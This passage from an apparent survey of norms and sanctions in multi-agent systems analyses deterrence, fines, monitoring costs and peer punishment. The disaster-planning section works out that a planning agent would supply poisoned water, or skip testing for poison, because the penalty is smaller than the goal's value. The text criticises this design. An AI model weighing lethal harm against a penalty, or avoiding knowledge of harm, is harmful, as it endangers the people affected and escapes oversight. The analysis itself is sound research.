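A deduction is the only penalty whose size the institution can fix in advance. Removal from the competition, the penalty that Ye and Steinhardt used, cancels all of an agent's later rewards, so it deters less as the end approaches. In a simulation of 15 rounds, an agent removed after round 3 loses 12 rounds of rewards, while one removed after round 14 loses only one.

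Nardin and colleagues distinguish suspension, which blocks an act for a limited period, from regimentation, which always blocks it. They also distinguish penalties that the violator notices from those it does not. If a trading partner quietly stops trusting an agent, the agent may lose business without connecting the loss to what it did, in which case it learns nothing from the penalty.

Penalties can also rise with the seriousness of the breach. In the traffic rules of *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), a self-driving car gets 1 point for exceeding the speed limit by less than 10 miles per hour, 2 points for 10 to 19, and 3 points for 20 or more. When the planner has to choose among plans that break rules, it prefers the one with the fewest points. This discourages worse speeding only up to 20 miles per hour over the limit, because going 50 over gets the same 3 points as going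 20 over.

### Sanctions as rules of their own

In most of the notations described earlier, the penalty is part of the norm. In NPL(s), the programming language in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, it is a separate rule. A norm lists the sanction rules to check when an agent fulfils or fails an obligation, and each sanction rule has its own condition. When Alice misses her three-second deadline, the rule creates a fine of 20 unless she is in an emergency. The norm that obliges Bob to collect the fine multiplies it by the factor that applies at the time, here 10, so Alice owes 200.

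The emergency clause is part of the sanction, not the norm, so Alice still violates the norm when she has an emergency, as with the justified exceptions described earlier. Keeping norms and sanctions in separate rules also allows several norms to share one sanction, or one norm to lead to different sanctions depending on the offender's history.

A case study of a yogurt-filling plant bases penalties on an agent's record. A filling station's control program rates the valve program by how far its bottles are from the ordered level. If the valve's record falls below a threshold, the station orders it to correct its estimate of the flow. After three bad bottles in a row, the station orders it to clean itself. After five, the plant's own program can stop sending orders to that station or call for a human repair. These penalties are unusual because they correct faults but do little to deter them,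 since a valve that misjudges thick yogurt gains nothing from the mistake. The study shows that the language can express such rules, but leaves measurements in the real plant for later.

The NPL(s) interpreter only works out that a sanction is due. An agent, the environment or a further norm has to carry it out, and if it is a further norm, the problem of getting agents to obey arises again. Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos explain this problem in *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms* by arguing that a norm expresses what somebody else wants from the agent it binds, so the agent has no reason to act on it without a penalty.

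In their example, a student needs a library book for two weeks, but the library wants it back after one. The library cannot issue fines, so it considers obliging a finance agent to do so. Without that obligation, there are two equilibria. In one the student returns the book on time, and in the other the student keeps it. With the obligation, returning the book on time is the only equilibrium, provided that the student cares more about avoiding a fine than about anything else. But the finance agent faces no penalty for ignoring its obligation. The result depends on the assumption that it would impose the fine, although by Oren and colleagues' argument, an obligation alone should not motivate it to do so.

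A chain of penalties like this ends once someone or something can force the punishment on the violator. In the NPL(s) example, the environment removes Bob from the system if he fails to collect the fine. The chain can also end with an enforcer that wants to punish, for instance because it keeps part of each fine. This is riskier because such an enforcer also profits from fining the innocent.

### When a penalty deters

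Let *g* be what an agent gains by a violation, *p* the probability that it receives the penalty, and *f* the size of the penalty. Obeying gives it 0 by comparison, and violating gives it *g* − *pf* on average. A self-interested agent therefore obeys when

*pf* > *g*.

In the corridor, *g* is 4. If the cameras lead to a fine for a quarter of wrong-way trips, *p* is 0.25 and the fine has to exceed 4/0.25 = 16. The present fine of 5 has an expected value of 1.25, so a violator still gains 2.75 units on average.

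Monitors also make false accusations. If *q* is the probability that an obedient agent receives the penalty, obeying gives −*qf* instead of 0. Obeying is then better when −*qf* > *g* − *pf*, which rearranges to

(*p* − *q*)*f* > *g*.

An agent can avoid only the difference between the two risks, so only the difference deters.

| Chance of a fine for a violator, *p* | Chance of a fine for an obedient robot, *q* | The fine has to exceed |
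|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | No fine is enough |

False accusations raise the fine that the operator needs, and obedient robots that are wrongly accused then pay this higher fine. At *q* = 0.05 and a fine just over 20, each obedient robot loses about 1 unit per trip on average to false accusations. This is one reason why a fine that deters violations may not be the best fine for everyone. The best fine also depends on the cost of monitoring.

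The last row of the table resembles the simplest reporting rule that Ye and Steinhardt tested, under which false reports could get compliant agents removed nearly as fast as violators. Removal is about the most severe penalty possible in those simulations, but an agent that expects to be removed whether or not it complies has little reason to comply.

### Where the condition breaks down

The inequality assumes that the agent can pay, knows the chances of being fined, cares about later losses as much as present gains, and will still be present under the same name when the fine is due. Each assumption can fail, and the corridor figures show by how much. In all four cases below, *p* is 0.25, *q* is 0 and the fine is 20, so the fine should deter the agent.

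Suppose a robot has only 10 units in its account. It cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is 2.5 units and it drives the wrong way, even if the operator raises the fine to 200. The operator could instead require a deposit of more than 16 units before a robot enters the building, raise *p* above 0.4, or use a non-monetary penalty such as suspension.

A robot that misjudges *p* acts on its own estimate. If it believes the chance of a fine is 0.15, it expects to lose 3 units and save 4. Robots that learn from experience can easily form such beliefs. The chance of making five wrong-way trips without a fine is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so roughly a quarter of the robots that try it five times will have seen no evidence of enforcement. An overestimate helps the operator, but only until the robots correct it.

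Delay weakens a penalty for an agent that discounts the future. If a robot values each unit 10% less for every step it has to wait, and the fine arrives ten steps after the trip, the fine counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its amount. The expected loss is then about 1.7 units, and the fine would have to exceed 46 to deter the trip. Deducting the fine immediately avoids having to raise it to offset the delay.

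Cheap new identities weaken fines much as an empty account does. If a robot's owner can abandon the account and register the robot again for 3 units, no fine can cost the owner more than 3, and the expected loss is 0.75. A new identity also erases a bad record, which defeats any penalty that works through reputation or rises with repeated offences. Under the reputation rules for reporters described earlier, a newcomer starts with more credibility than an agent with one false report, so an agent caught lying would benefit from returning under a new identity. Registering owners instead of robots would prevent this, and so would requiring a deposit that owners lose if they leave with fines unpaid.

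### Penalties inside a decision process

In a survey of earlier designs, Alcaraz describes some agents that break a norm only when they cannot comply, and others that compare the expected utility of complying with that of violating. The deterrence condition applies to the second kind, which researchers have built in quite different ways.

One way is to put the penalty into a Markov decision process. This is a model of an environment that lists its states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Standard algorithms can then find a policy, meaning the best action for every state. Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, add norms as follows:

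1. The agent starts with a model of the environment that contains no norms.
2. For each norm that it is prepared to break, it makes a copy of the model and changes the copy to show life after the penalty, with different actions available or different results from the same actions.
3. It deletes the actions that would break any other norm, so that it cannot even consider them.
4. It connects the models. If a forbidden action used to lead to some state with probability *T*, it now leads to that state in the penalty copy with probability *pT*, and in the original with probability (1 − *p*)*T*.
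5. It computes the best policy for the connected model.

In this version, the penalty never changes the rewards directly and harms the agent only by worsening its later options. Suppose the operator bars offenders from the corridor for good, and the robot then loses 2 extra units on each later trip. If the chance of another trip after each one is 0.9, the robot expects nine more trips and would lose 18 units. A quarter of that is 4.5, so it obeys. If the chance is 0.8, the robot expects only four more trips and would lose 8 units. A quarter of that is 2, so it drives the wrong way. The model calculates these losses without anyone having to assign a value to the ban. In the state-based tuple described earlier, from later work by Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, the penalty also lowers the agent's reward directly.

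### Goals minus penalties

The planner by Shams and colleagues finds every plan, or sequence of actions, that achieves at least one goal. It scores each whole plan by adding the values of the goals achieved and subtracting the penalties for the norms broken. The agent may choose any plan with the highest score.

In the disaster scenario, an agent advises the people responding to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and requires medics, water and medicine. Organising a camp for survivors is worth 18 and requires a secure area and a shelter. Building a shelter too soon after detecting a shock costs 5, as mentioned earlier. The other norm says that once the agent has detected poison in the water, it must stop the supply within 2 time units or lose 10. The paper compares three plans:

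| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 25 | 25 |
| Hospital and camp, breaking the shelter norm twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 | 33 |
| Hospital and camp, breaking no norm | 25 + 18 | 43 |

The best plan also complies with the norms. If that plan were unavailable, the agent would break the shelter norm twice rather than give up the camp, because 18 is more than 10. Shams and colleagues intend this result, arguing that an agent is sometimes better off violating a norm when complying would make an important goal impossible.

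None of the three plans breaks the water norm, and the paper gives no score for one that does, but the definitions are enough to calculate it. Medicine takes 3 time units to arrive, and no action turns the water back on. If the agent detects poison before it sends for medicine, obeying the norm cuts off the water before the medicine arrives. The hospital then never has everything it needs, and the agent forgoes 25 units. Ignoring the norm carries a penalty of 10. Supplying poisoned water therefore scores 15 units higher than obeying the norm, and the planner would recommend it.

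The order of events matters in a way it should not. If the medicine is already on its way when the agent detects the poison, the agent can wait for the delivery and then stop the water in time. It keeps the full 25 because the planner counts a goal as achieved if all its requirements are true at a single moment. The agent can also choose not to test for poison, in which case the norm never comes into force and the agent can supply the water without penalty.

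The planner does what its definition requires, so the fault lies in the numbers. The penalty of 10 does not depend on how many people would drink the water. If each poisoning counted as a loss of 5 and 20 people drank, the harm would be 100, and a penalty of that size would outweigh the hospital. A penalty just above 25 would also stop the agent in this scenario, but it would fail if somebody gave the hospital a higher value. These figures also assume that the penalty is certain. If violations were detected only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 50.

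However, a larger penalty for supplying poisoned water would give the agent more reason to avoid finding out whether the water is poisoned. Whoever writes the rule would have to add an obligation to test the water, with its own penalty, or make sure the pumps shut down automatically. It seems unwise to let an agent decide by subtracting the penalty from its gain when a violation can kill people.

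### Priorities and deadlines

Subtracting penalties from the value of goals requires measuring both on one scale. In N-2APL, an agent programming language that Alechina and colleagues presented in 2012, the programmer only has to rank goals and sanctions by priority. One item of higher priority outweighs any number of lower ones. An agent that ranks every obligation above its own goals is called social, and one with the opposite ranking is called selfish.

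The agent also has to fit its plans into the time available. It considers them from highest to lowest priority and adds each one to its schedule if the plans already there can still finish on time. It drops a plan that would break a prohibition with a higher priority than the plan's goal. Plans that need the agent's full attention run one after another, earliest deadline first, while others run alongside them.

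Suppose a reviewer has a family emergency that will take 3 hours and two reviews that will take 4 hours each. Paper 1 is due in 8 hours and paper 2 in 10, and being late with paper 2 brings the worse sanction. The agent schedules the emergency first, then paper 2. Paper 1 would then be finished after 11 hours, which is too late, so the agent drops it and accepts the blacklisting. If it had done the reviews in order of deadline, it would have finished paper 1 on time but missed the deadline for paper 2 and faced the worse sanction.

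This method is fast, with a running time that grows with the square of the number of plans. Finding the best possible set of plans is NP-complete, so Alechina and colleagues settle for a weaker standard, under which the agent never gives up a plan for one of lower priority. But if three plans have equal priority and one clashes with both of the others, the agent may choose that one and lose the other two.

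If an institution raises the fine from 16 to 20, an N-2APL agent will behave no differently unless the increase moves the fine past some goal in the agent's ranking. No number of small fines will stop the agent from violating a norm to pursue a goal that ranks above them. The probability of detection doesn't affect the schedule.

Deadlines create another problem. The agent incurs the sanction for a missed obligation once, at the deadline, and then drops the plan because no further sanction depends on it. A conference whose reviewer misses the deadline therefore never gets the review. An additional sanction for each day of delay would give the agent a reason to finish late rather than not at all. Prohibitions in N-2APL already work more like this, since the agent incurs a sanction each time it breaks one.

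### Turning a norm into a choice of plans

Many agent languages let a programmer write goals and, for each goal, several plans that might achieve it. Winikoff and colleagues use this to add norms without changing the language, by turning each norm into a goal with three plans: violate it, conform to it, or carry on because it does not apply. The programmer links this goal to the point in the agent's ordinary plans where the norm matters, and labels each plan with its costs and other qualities. The agent then picks a plan it likes at least as much as any other.

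Their example is a commuter who may walk, drive, share a ride or take public transport, which requires a ticket. Sharing a ride costs 3, driving 2 and a ticket 1. The anticipated fine for travelling without a ticket is 1.5, which already includes the commuter's sense of how likely a fine is. Winikoff and colleagues avoid saying that the agent multiplies the fine by its probability, because people tend not to do that. The commuter also weights the ticket price by a factor that reflects how willingly it pays for a public service. When work is too far away to walk, it chooses as follows:

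| Commuter | Choice |
|---|---|
| Has a car and does not care about sustainability | Drives |
| Has no car and does not care about sustainability | Shares a ride |
| Cares about sustainability and counts the ticket at half price | Takes public transport with a ticket |
| Cares about sustainability and counts the ticket at double price | Takes public transport without a ticket |
| Cares about sustainability and has a car that costs less to use than the ticket or the fine | Drives |

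The middle rows show the deterrence condition again. An agent that travels without a ticket gains the weighted price, which is 0.5 or 2. The anticipated fine of 1.5 deters it only when the weighted price is 0.5. A transport company that knew the fine and the fare but not the weighting could not predict who would buy a ticket.

The last row shows an effect that the condition leaves out. This commuter would have taken the train without the norm, but the ticket rule makes it avoid the train altogether. A steep fine in the corridor could likewise send robots through the loading bay, which might be worse for everyone. The example also labels travelling without a ticket with a loss of reputation, but the commuter's preferences compare only speed, cost and sustainability, so the label never affects the choice. This mistake is easy to make when an agent's values are spread over several lists.

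Agents built on language models can weigh a violation without a list of penalties. In *PAVE* (2026), an agent rates from 1 to 100 how strongly it believes others expect people to follow a rule, such as stopping at a red light. It also rates the benefit of breaking the rule, between 5 and 20 in routine conditions and higher in urgent ones, and judges whether the situation justifies the violation. This is probably closer to how people decide, but the ratings have no units, so an operator could not use them to calculate how large a fine would have to be to deter a violation.

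### A penalty and a price

A guaranteed charge of 5 units and a 25% chance of a 20-unit fine cost a purely self-interested agent the same on average. The legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished between such charges and fines in his 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*, defining a price as payment for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden.

Suppose a robot with an urgent parcel would save 12 units by driving the wrong way, but the others would lose 9. If the operator charges a toll of 9 for every wrong-way trip, the robot pays and goes. The group gains 3 units, nobody has grounds to complain, and the toll stays the same however often the robot has paid it before. If the trip is forbidden and the robot pays a fine of 9, it has still done wrong, and the operator may respond with a larger fine next time or a ban.

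Cooter argued that people respond differently to prices and sanctions. A price rises gradually with the amount of an activity, so small changes in the price lead to small changes in behaviour. A sanction starts abruptly at the line between permitted and forbidden, so people stay just within what is permitted. They react strongly if the line moves and much less if the sanction grows. He recommended prices where officials can measure the harm, and sanctions where they can tell what people ought to do but can't measure the harm. By that test, a toll would be enough for the corridor, since the harm is known to be 9 units. The poisoned water calls for a sanction, and the planner's mistake was to treat the penalty as a price.

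The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a well-known case of the confusion in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks they only counted the parents who came late to collect their children. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about 3 dollars, for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those six rose over the following weeks and settled at almost twice its earlier level, while the four centres without a fine showed no such rise. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept coming late.

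Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have seen a teacher's waiting as a kindness that they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service with a price. Or they may not have known what would happen to persistent latecomers, and perhaps feared that the centre would expel their child, until they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Under the second explanation, the parents were ordinary self-interested agents whose estimate of *f* had fallen, and the deterrence condition explains what they did. Both explanations fit the data, including the lateness that continued after the fine ended.

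In *Freakonomics* (2005), Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner objected that the fine was too small. A parent who came late every day would have paid about 60 dollars a month, a sixth of the regular fee. They expected that a fine of 100 dollars would have ended the late pickups but caused much ill will. The experiment also covered only ten centres in one city. It is good evidence that a low fine can be worse than none when people had been complying for other reasons, but it does not show that fines generally backfire.

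An agent that only maximises its own return has no such other reasons for a fine to displace, but it can still mistake the fine for its full liability. Agents that respond to norms as norms may need to be told that the act was wrong as well as penalised for it. Nardin and colleagues describe a simulation by Andrighetto and Villatoro that compared two ways of punishing such agents. One imposed only a penalty, and the other added a message that a norm existed and deserved respect. Adding the message produced more compliance.

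## The costs of violation and of enforcement

A rule that deters violations can still leave the agents worse off overall if detecting and punishing violations costs more than the violations would have. To find out whether it does, the corridor's operator has to keep four amounts separate. Suppose checking the camera recording of one passage costs 2 units.

| Amount | In the corridor | Who gains or loses it |
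|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | 9 units for each wrong-way trip | The nine other robots lose it |
| Violator's gain | 4 units for an ordinary trip | The violator gains it |
| Cost of monitoring | 2 units for each check | The operator loses it |
| Cost of punishing | Depends on the penalty | The operator, the violator or a third party loses it |

The societal cost of a violation is the harm it does to others, and the enforcement cost is the cost of monitoring and punishing. As before, an ordinary violation leaves the group 5 units worse off, which is the harm minus the violator's gain. The operator has to count that gain to tell a wasteful violation from a useful one.

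### Fines and suspensions

A fine of 40 units takes 40 from the violator and gives 40 to the operator. Economists call this a transfer, because the total stays the same apart from the cost of collecting the money. If the operator instead suspends the robot until it has missed deliveries worth 40 units to it, the robot loses just as much, so the suspension deters it equally well, but nobody receives the 40 units. The people waiting for the parcels also lose something.

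Suspensions can harm the people a rule is meant to protect. In the Cournot experiment described earlier, suspending a firm reduced supply, so customers faced higher prices during the suspension.

The difference matters only when the institution imposes the penalty. If the threat of suspension stops every violation, no robot is suspended and no deliveries are lost. But some robots will drive the wrong way whatever the penalty, for example because their maps are wrong. Suspending them loses their deliveries without deterring other robots like them.

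### Becker's model

The standard way to weigh these costs comes from economics. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asks how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. Both numbers may be above zero because enforcement is expensive. According to figures Becker cites, American governments spent over $4 billion on police, courts and corrections in 1965, and private precautions such as alarms and guards cost about $2 billion more. The estimated direct cost of the crimes was about $15 billion.

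Becker adds up three kinds of loss. Let *O* be the number of offences, *p* the probability that an offender is convicted, and *f* the size of the punishment.

- Net damage, *D*(*O*), is the harm from the offences minus the offenders' gain.
- The cost of catching and convicting offenders, *C*(*p*, *O*), rises with both the probability of conviction and the number of offences.
- The cost of punishment is *bpfO*. Here *pO* is the number of punished offenders, each of whom loses *f*, and *b* is the amount society loses for each unit an offender loses.

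The total social loss is

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*.

*b* is close to 0 for a fine but more than 1 for prison, because the prisoner loses freedom and the public also pays for the guards. The number of offences depends on *p* and *f*, so the institution chooses *p* and *f* to minimize *L*. This means there is an optimal amount of crime, as Fleury (2019) puts it in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*.

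In the corridor, let *v* be the share of passages in which a robot drives the wrong way on an ordinary trip. The loss per passage is then 5*v* + 2*p* + *bpfv*. Suppose that 5% of passages go the wrong way because of faulty maps, the operator checks one passage in ten, and the penalty is worth 40 units to the violator:

- With a fine, the loss is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 units per passage.
- With a suspension and *b* = 1, punishment adds 0.1 × 40 × 0.05 = 0.2, for a loss of 0.65.

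Even a fine, which is a transfer, can lead to waste. Becker notes that theft also looks like a transfer, yet thieves use time and equipment that could have produced something. Similarly, a robot that expects to lose 4 units per trip in fines has a reason to spend almost that much on hiding from the cameras, and nobody benefits from that spending.

### Rare checks and high fines

A self-interested agent obeys when the expected fine, *pf*, exceeds its gain, so the operator can achieve the same deterrence with many checks and a low fine or with few checks and a high fine. Becker's model favours few checks and high fines because checks use resources and raising the fine uses hardly any. The table assumes that a check always reveals a wrong-way trip and never leads to a false accusation. The chances and costs must be slightly higher than those shown.

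| Fine | Chance of a check needed to deter a 4-unit gain | Monitoring cost per passage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose each robot has a deposit of 40 units, which is the most it can be fined. The operator then has to check just over a tenth of passages, at a cost of about 0.2 units per passage. If every robot would otherwise drive the wrong way, this prevents a loss of 5 units per passage. Enforcement is worth its cost if robots would otherwise drive the wrong way in more than 0.2/5 = 4% of passages.

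One limit on Becker's advice is how large a deposit owners can afford. A deposit of 400 would cut monitoring costs by another nine tenths, but owners without 400 units to spare could not use the building.

The risk of false accusations also limits how large a fine can usefully be. A mistaken fine of 400 can cost an obedient robot as much as it would gain from a hundred wrong-way trips. Even if such mistakes are rare enough to cost little on average, a risk-averse owner may keep its robots out of the corridor.

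High fines for small offences also leave no room for higher fines for serious ones. Suppose a robot driving the wrong way could save another 3 units by ramming a robot in its path. If it already stands to lose its whole deposit, ramming adds nothing to the penalty it faces, unless it makes a check more likely. This is a practical reason, separate from fairness, to make penalties proportionate. The operator needs to keep the fine for wrong-way driving well below the most a robot can pay.

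Finally, agents learn little about enforcement from rare checks. If the operator checks 10% of passages, about 59% of robots that make five wrong-way trips will not be fined for any of them, and at 1% the figure is 95%. Robots that learn only from experience would mostly conclude that nobody enforces the rule. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to a change in the punishment. If that is true of the agents in a system, halving the checks and doubling the fine would increase violations. The advice to check rarely and fine heavily therefore suits agents that calculate with published probabilities better than agents that learn by trial and error.

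### Violations that benefit the group

The urgent trip from the previous section should go ahead, because the group gains 3 units from it. A toll on every trip would permit it, but an operator that checks only some passages has to charge more to make up for the trips it misses. For the expected fine to equal the harm, the fine has to be the harm divided by the probability of detection. With a harm of 9 and *p* = 0.25, the fine is 9/0.25 = 36.

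| Fine at *p* = 0.25 | Expected penalty | Trip worth 4 (group loses 5) | Trip worth 7 (group loses 2) | Trip worth 12 (group gains 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | Deterred | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 36 | 9 | Deterred | Deterred | Goes ahead |
| 50 | 12.5 | Deterred | Deterred | Deterred |

Only the fine of 36 gives the right result in all three columns, and any fine above 48 prevents the urgent trip. The operator could divide each 36-unit fine among the nine other robots. Each would receive 4 units for a quarter of the wrong-way trips, an average of 1 unit per trip, which equals its loss on each one.

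Unlike an exception for urgent trips, this approach never requires the operator to verify that a trip is urgent. The robot can already value the trip and gains nothing by misstating that value. But the operator does have to know how much harm the trip does to the other robots. If it underestimates that harm, robots will make trips whose harm to the others exceeds their own gain.

Charging for the full harm also takes more monitoring. With fines limited to 40, the operator must check 9/40 = 22.5% of passages, which takes 0.45 units per passage instead of 0.2. The additional checks only affect trips worth between 4 and 9 units to the robot. To deter trips worth 7, for example, the operator would have to check just over 17.5% of passages, which takes 0.15 units more per passage than deterring ordinary trips. Each of these trips loses the group 2 units, so the extra checks are worthwhile only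 if such trips would otherwise make up more than 7.5% of passages. If they are rarer, the operator should tolerate them.

### When the institution keeps the fines

Fagundes and colleagues measured both sides of an institution's accounts in their lane simulation. The agents know the norms and the probability of detection, but not where the other agents are. The institution's cost at time step *t* is

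*K*(*t*) = monitoring cost + sanctioning cost.

Each sanction costs the institution 0.05 reward units to carry out. The monitoring cost per step is

1.1^(10*μβ*) × 10⁻³,

where *μ* is the number of agents and *β* the detection probability. The term 10*μβ* has to be an exponent, since Fagundes and colleagues describe the cost as growing exponentially with both quantities. With ten agents, monitoring costs about 0.0013 units per step at a detection probability of 0.03, and about 0.0035 at 0.13.

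The institution's income comes from the penalties. It made the largest profit at a detection probability of 0.03 and remained profitable up to about 0.09. But Fagundes and colleagues warn that at 0.03 self-interested agents may cause so many coordination problems that the norms become useless. They report the institution's profit but not the number of violations or blocked lanes, so their results do not show how bad the traffic was at 0.03.

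The number of violations is also hard to work out from the profit because, as mentioned earlier, the penalty is 0.1 units in the text but 1.0 in the norm's template. At a detection probability of 0.09, monitoring costs about 0.0024 units per step. To break even with a penalty of 0.1, the institution would have to impose about 0.047 sanctions per step, since it keeps 0.05 from each. With a penalty of 1.0, it would need only about 0.0025. The same profit could therefore mean nearly 20 times as many detected violations under one penalty as under the other.

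The corridor shows why profit is a poor guide for an institution. Suppose that the operator keeps the fines of 40 units and chooses how many passages to check:

| Share of passages checked | What ordinary robots do | Operator's result per passage | Group's loss per passage, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | All drive the wrong way, since 3.96 is less than 4 | 3.96 − 0.20 = 3.76 profit | 5.20 |
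| 10.1% | All obey, since 4.04 is more than 4 | 0.20 loss | 0.20 |

An operator that maximises its own profit will check slightly too few passages to deter anyone. An institution that works for the whole group has to accept a loss on enforcement, which somebody else has to cover. One solution is to charge every robot a small entry fee and pass the fines on to the robots that were harmed.

### Punishment by peers

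In systems with no institution, the agents have to punish each other. Mahmoud, Miles and Luck (2016), in *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment*, give the example of a file-sharing network whose members block anyone who downloads files but shares few or no files in return. A member that blocks a free rider loses access to any files the free rider does share. Each punisher bears this loss alone, while every member benefits if the free rider shares more. A self-interested agent would therefore rather leave the punishing to others, which creates a second social dilemma.

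The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a solution in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In Axelrod's simulation, 20 agents repeatedly had the chance to defect, with these payoffs:

| Event | Effect on the agent that acts | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting | +3 | −1 for each of the 19 others |
| Punishing a defector | −2 | −9 for the defector |
| Punishing an agent that saw a defection and did not punish it | −2 | −9 for that agent |

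The last row is the metanorm, a norm that obliges agents to enforce another norm. Without it, an agent only loses 2 points by punishing a defector, but under the metanorm an agent that fails to punish may lose 9 points for every agent that notices. If *m* is the average number of agents that would punish the failure, a self-interested agent does better by punishing the defector when 9*m* > 2, that is, when *m* > 2/9.

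An agent's boldness determined how large a risk of being seen it would take when defecting, and its vengefulness was its probability of punishing. Agents with high scores had more offspring, and these traits occasionally changed at random. Axelrod ran each version five times for 100 generations. A norm against defection became established in all five runs with metanorms, but without them it became partly established in only one.

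In principle, a metanorm needs another metanorm to support it, since an agent also loses 2 points when it punishes a lenient agent. Axelrod avoided an endless series of metanorms by assuming that one trait controls both kinds of punishment, so an agent that punishes defectors also punishes lenient agents. *The evolution of metanorms* replicates the model and generally supports Axelrod's results, but not the suggestion that the two kinds of punishment have to be linked. Agents with separate probabilities for punishing defectors and punishing lenient agents did better.

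A bigger problem is that the norm usually collapsed when later researchers ran re-implementations for far longer than 100 generations. This is probably because an established norm removes the pressure that keeps agents vengeful. When almost nobody defects, agents almost never lose 2 points for punishing or 9 for failing to, so vengefulness barely affects their scores. Random changes can then reduce vengefulness until defecting improves an agent's score again. Mahmoud and colleagues also see the evolutionary approach as a major problem, and replace it with agents that learn from their own results.

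Peer punishment can reduce the group's total payoff more than the offence does. In Axelrod's model, a defector gains 3 points and the other agents lose 19 in total, so the group loses 16. Each punishment takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher, so if two agents punish the same defection, the group loses another 22. These losses may still be worthwhile if they prevent enough later defections, but the model doesn't limit how many witnesses can punish the same act. An institution can avoid repeated punishment by imposing one penalty per violation.

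Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when agents have a limited budget for punishing others in each round. An agent that has used up its budget cannot punish anyone until the next round. Under this restriction, metanorms established a norm only in limited cases. A technique that adjusted each punishment to the offender's recent record and the punisher's remaining budget worked better. Milder punishments use less of the budget, so an agent that punishes occasional offenders lightly has more left for persistent ones.

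### Where to punish harder

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, studied how punishers should distribute their effort. Their agents occupy a square grid of up to 1,200 by 1,200 places, and each belongs to five overlapping groups of five neighbours. In every group, an agent either contributes 1 unit to a common pool or contributes nothing. In the main tests, the simulation multiplies the pool by 2.5 and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit. Agents tend to copy neighbours that earn more. There are four types:

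- Cooperators contribute but never punish.
- Defectors do neither.
- Uniform punishers contribute, and charge each defector in the group a fixed fine at a fixed cost to themselves.
- Responsive punishers do the same, but double both the fine and their own cost in certain groups.

In one version, responsive punishers doubled the fine when at least half of the group contributed. In the other, they doubled it when fewer than half did. With a punishment cost of 0.4, defectors stopped dominating at a basic fine of about 0.46 in the first version and 0.54 in the second, a difference of about 15%.

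Harsh penalties work better where defectors are few, even though the places with the most defectors might seem to need them more, because of what punishers pay. A lone punisher facing four defectors would pay 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 units to impose doubled fines on all of them, and would then earn so little that its neighbours would not copy it. In a group with one defector, the doubled fine costs the punisher only 0.8, and a defector that starts contributing is surrounded by others that already do. Cooperation therefore spreads outwards from the places where it is already common.

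The 15% comes from comparing the threshold when the fine is doubled in cooperative groups with the threshold when it is doubled in uncooperative ones, although the abstract describes it as a saving compared with uniform enforcement. That description is partly defensible, since uniform punishers did most of the enforcement in the second version once the fine was high enough, but a simulation with only uniform punishers would have been a cleaner comparison. The 15% also refers to the basic fine, and responsive punishers in cooperative groups impose twice that amount at twice the cost, so a lower threshold does not by itself show that the agents spent less on punishment. When the grid began with large blocks of identical agents instead of a random mixture, the second version's threshold fell to 0.51, which narrowed the gap.

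The lesson applies to agents that copy successful neighbours and give up some of their own gains to punish others. It gives the corridor's operator no reason to be more lenient at times of day when most robots break the rule, because robots that compare their gain with the expected penalty respond to the penalty equally well whatever the others do.

### Fitting norms to a goal for the whole system

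A designer often knows which result it wants, such as short delivery times, but not which behaviour would produce it, and has to find norms that lead to that result. Nils Bulling and Mehdi Dastani call this norm-based mechanism design, after the branch of economics that designs auctions and voting rules for self-interested participants. The designer states which outcome is best for each combination of preferences the agents might have, then looks for norms and sanctions under which agents that pursue their own preferences reach that outcome in equilibrium. If an ordinary corridor trip is worth 4 units and an urgent one 12, any expected penalty between 4 and 12 stops the ordinary trips but not the urgent ones.

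Designers can misjudge how norms affect a system's goal. In an example by Dell'Anna and colleagues, a road 10 kilometres long has a speed limit of 15 kilometres per hour and a fine of 10,000 euros. The goal is that no car stays on the road for more than 35 minutes. The fine makes drivers obey the limit, but a car that obeys takes at least 40 minutes, so the system misses its goal. The designer could raise the limit to 20 kilometres per hour, which allows a car to finish in 30 minutes, or cut the fine to 5 euros, so that more drivers break the limit.

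Cutting the fine and raising the limit both help with drivers who only compare costs. But cutting the fine leaves in place a rule that the institution wants drivers to break, and still penalises them for breaking it. Drivers who obey rules for their own sake would still be late. Raising the limit is better if the institution can do so.

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a program that adjusts sanctions while the system runs. They tested it on simulated traffic on a two-lane ring road, with one norm about speed and another about the distance between cars. The goals were short lap times and few stationary cars. The program works as follows:

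1. It records whether cars obey each norm and whether the traffic meets the goals, along with conditions such as the density of traffic.
2. From these records, a Bayesian network (a model of how the probabilities of different facts depend on each other) estimates how likely the goals are when cars obey or break each norm.
3. If the goals are not likely enough, the program works out whether more or fewer violations of each norm would help.
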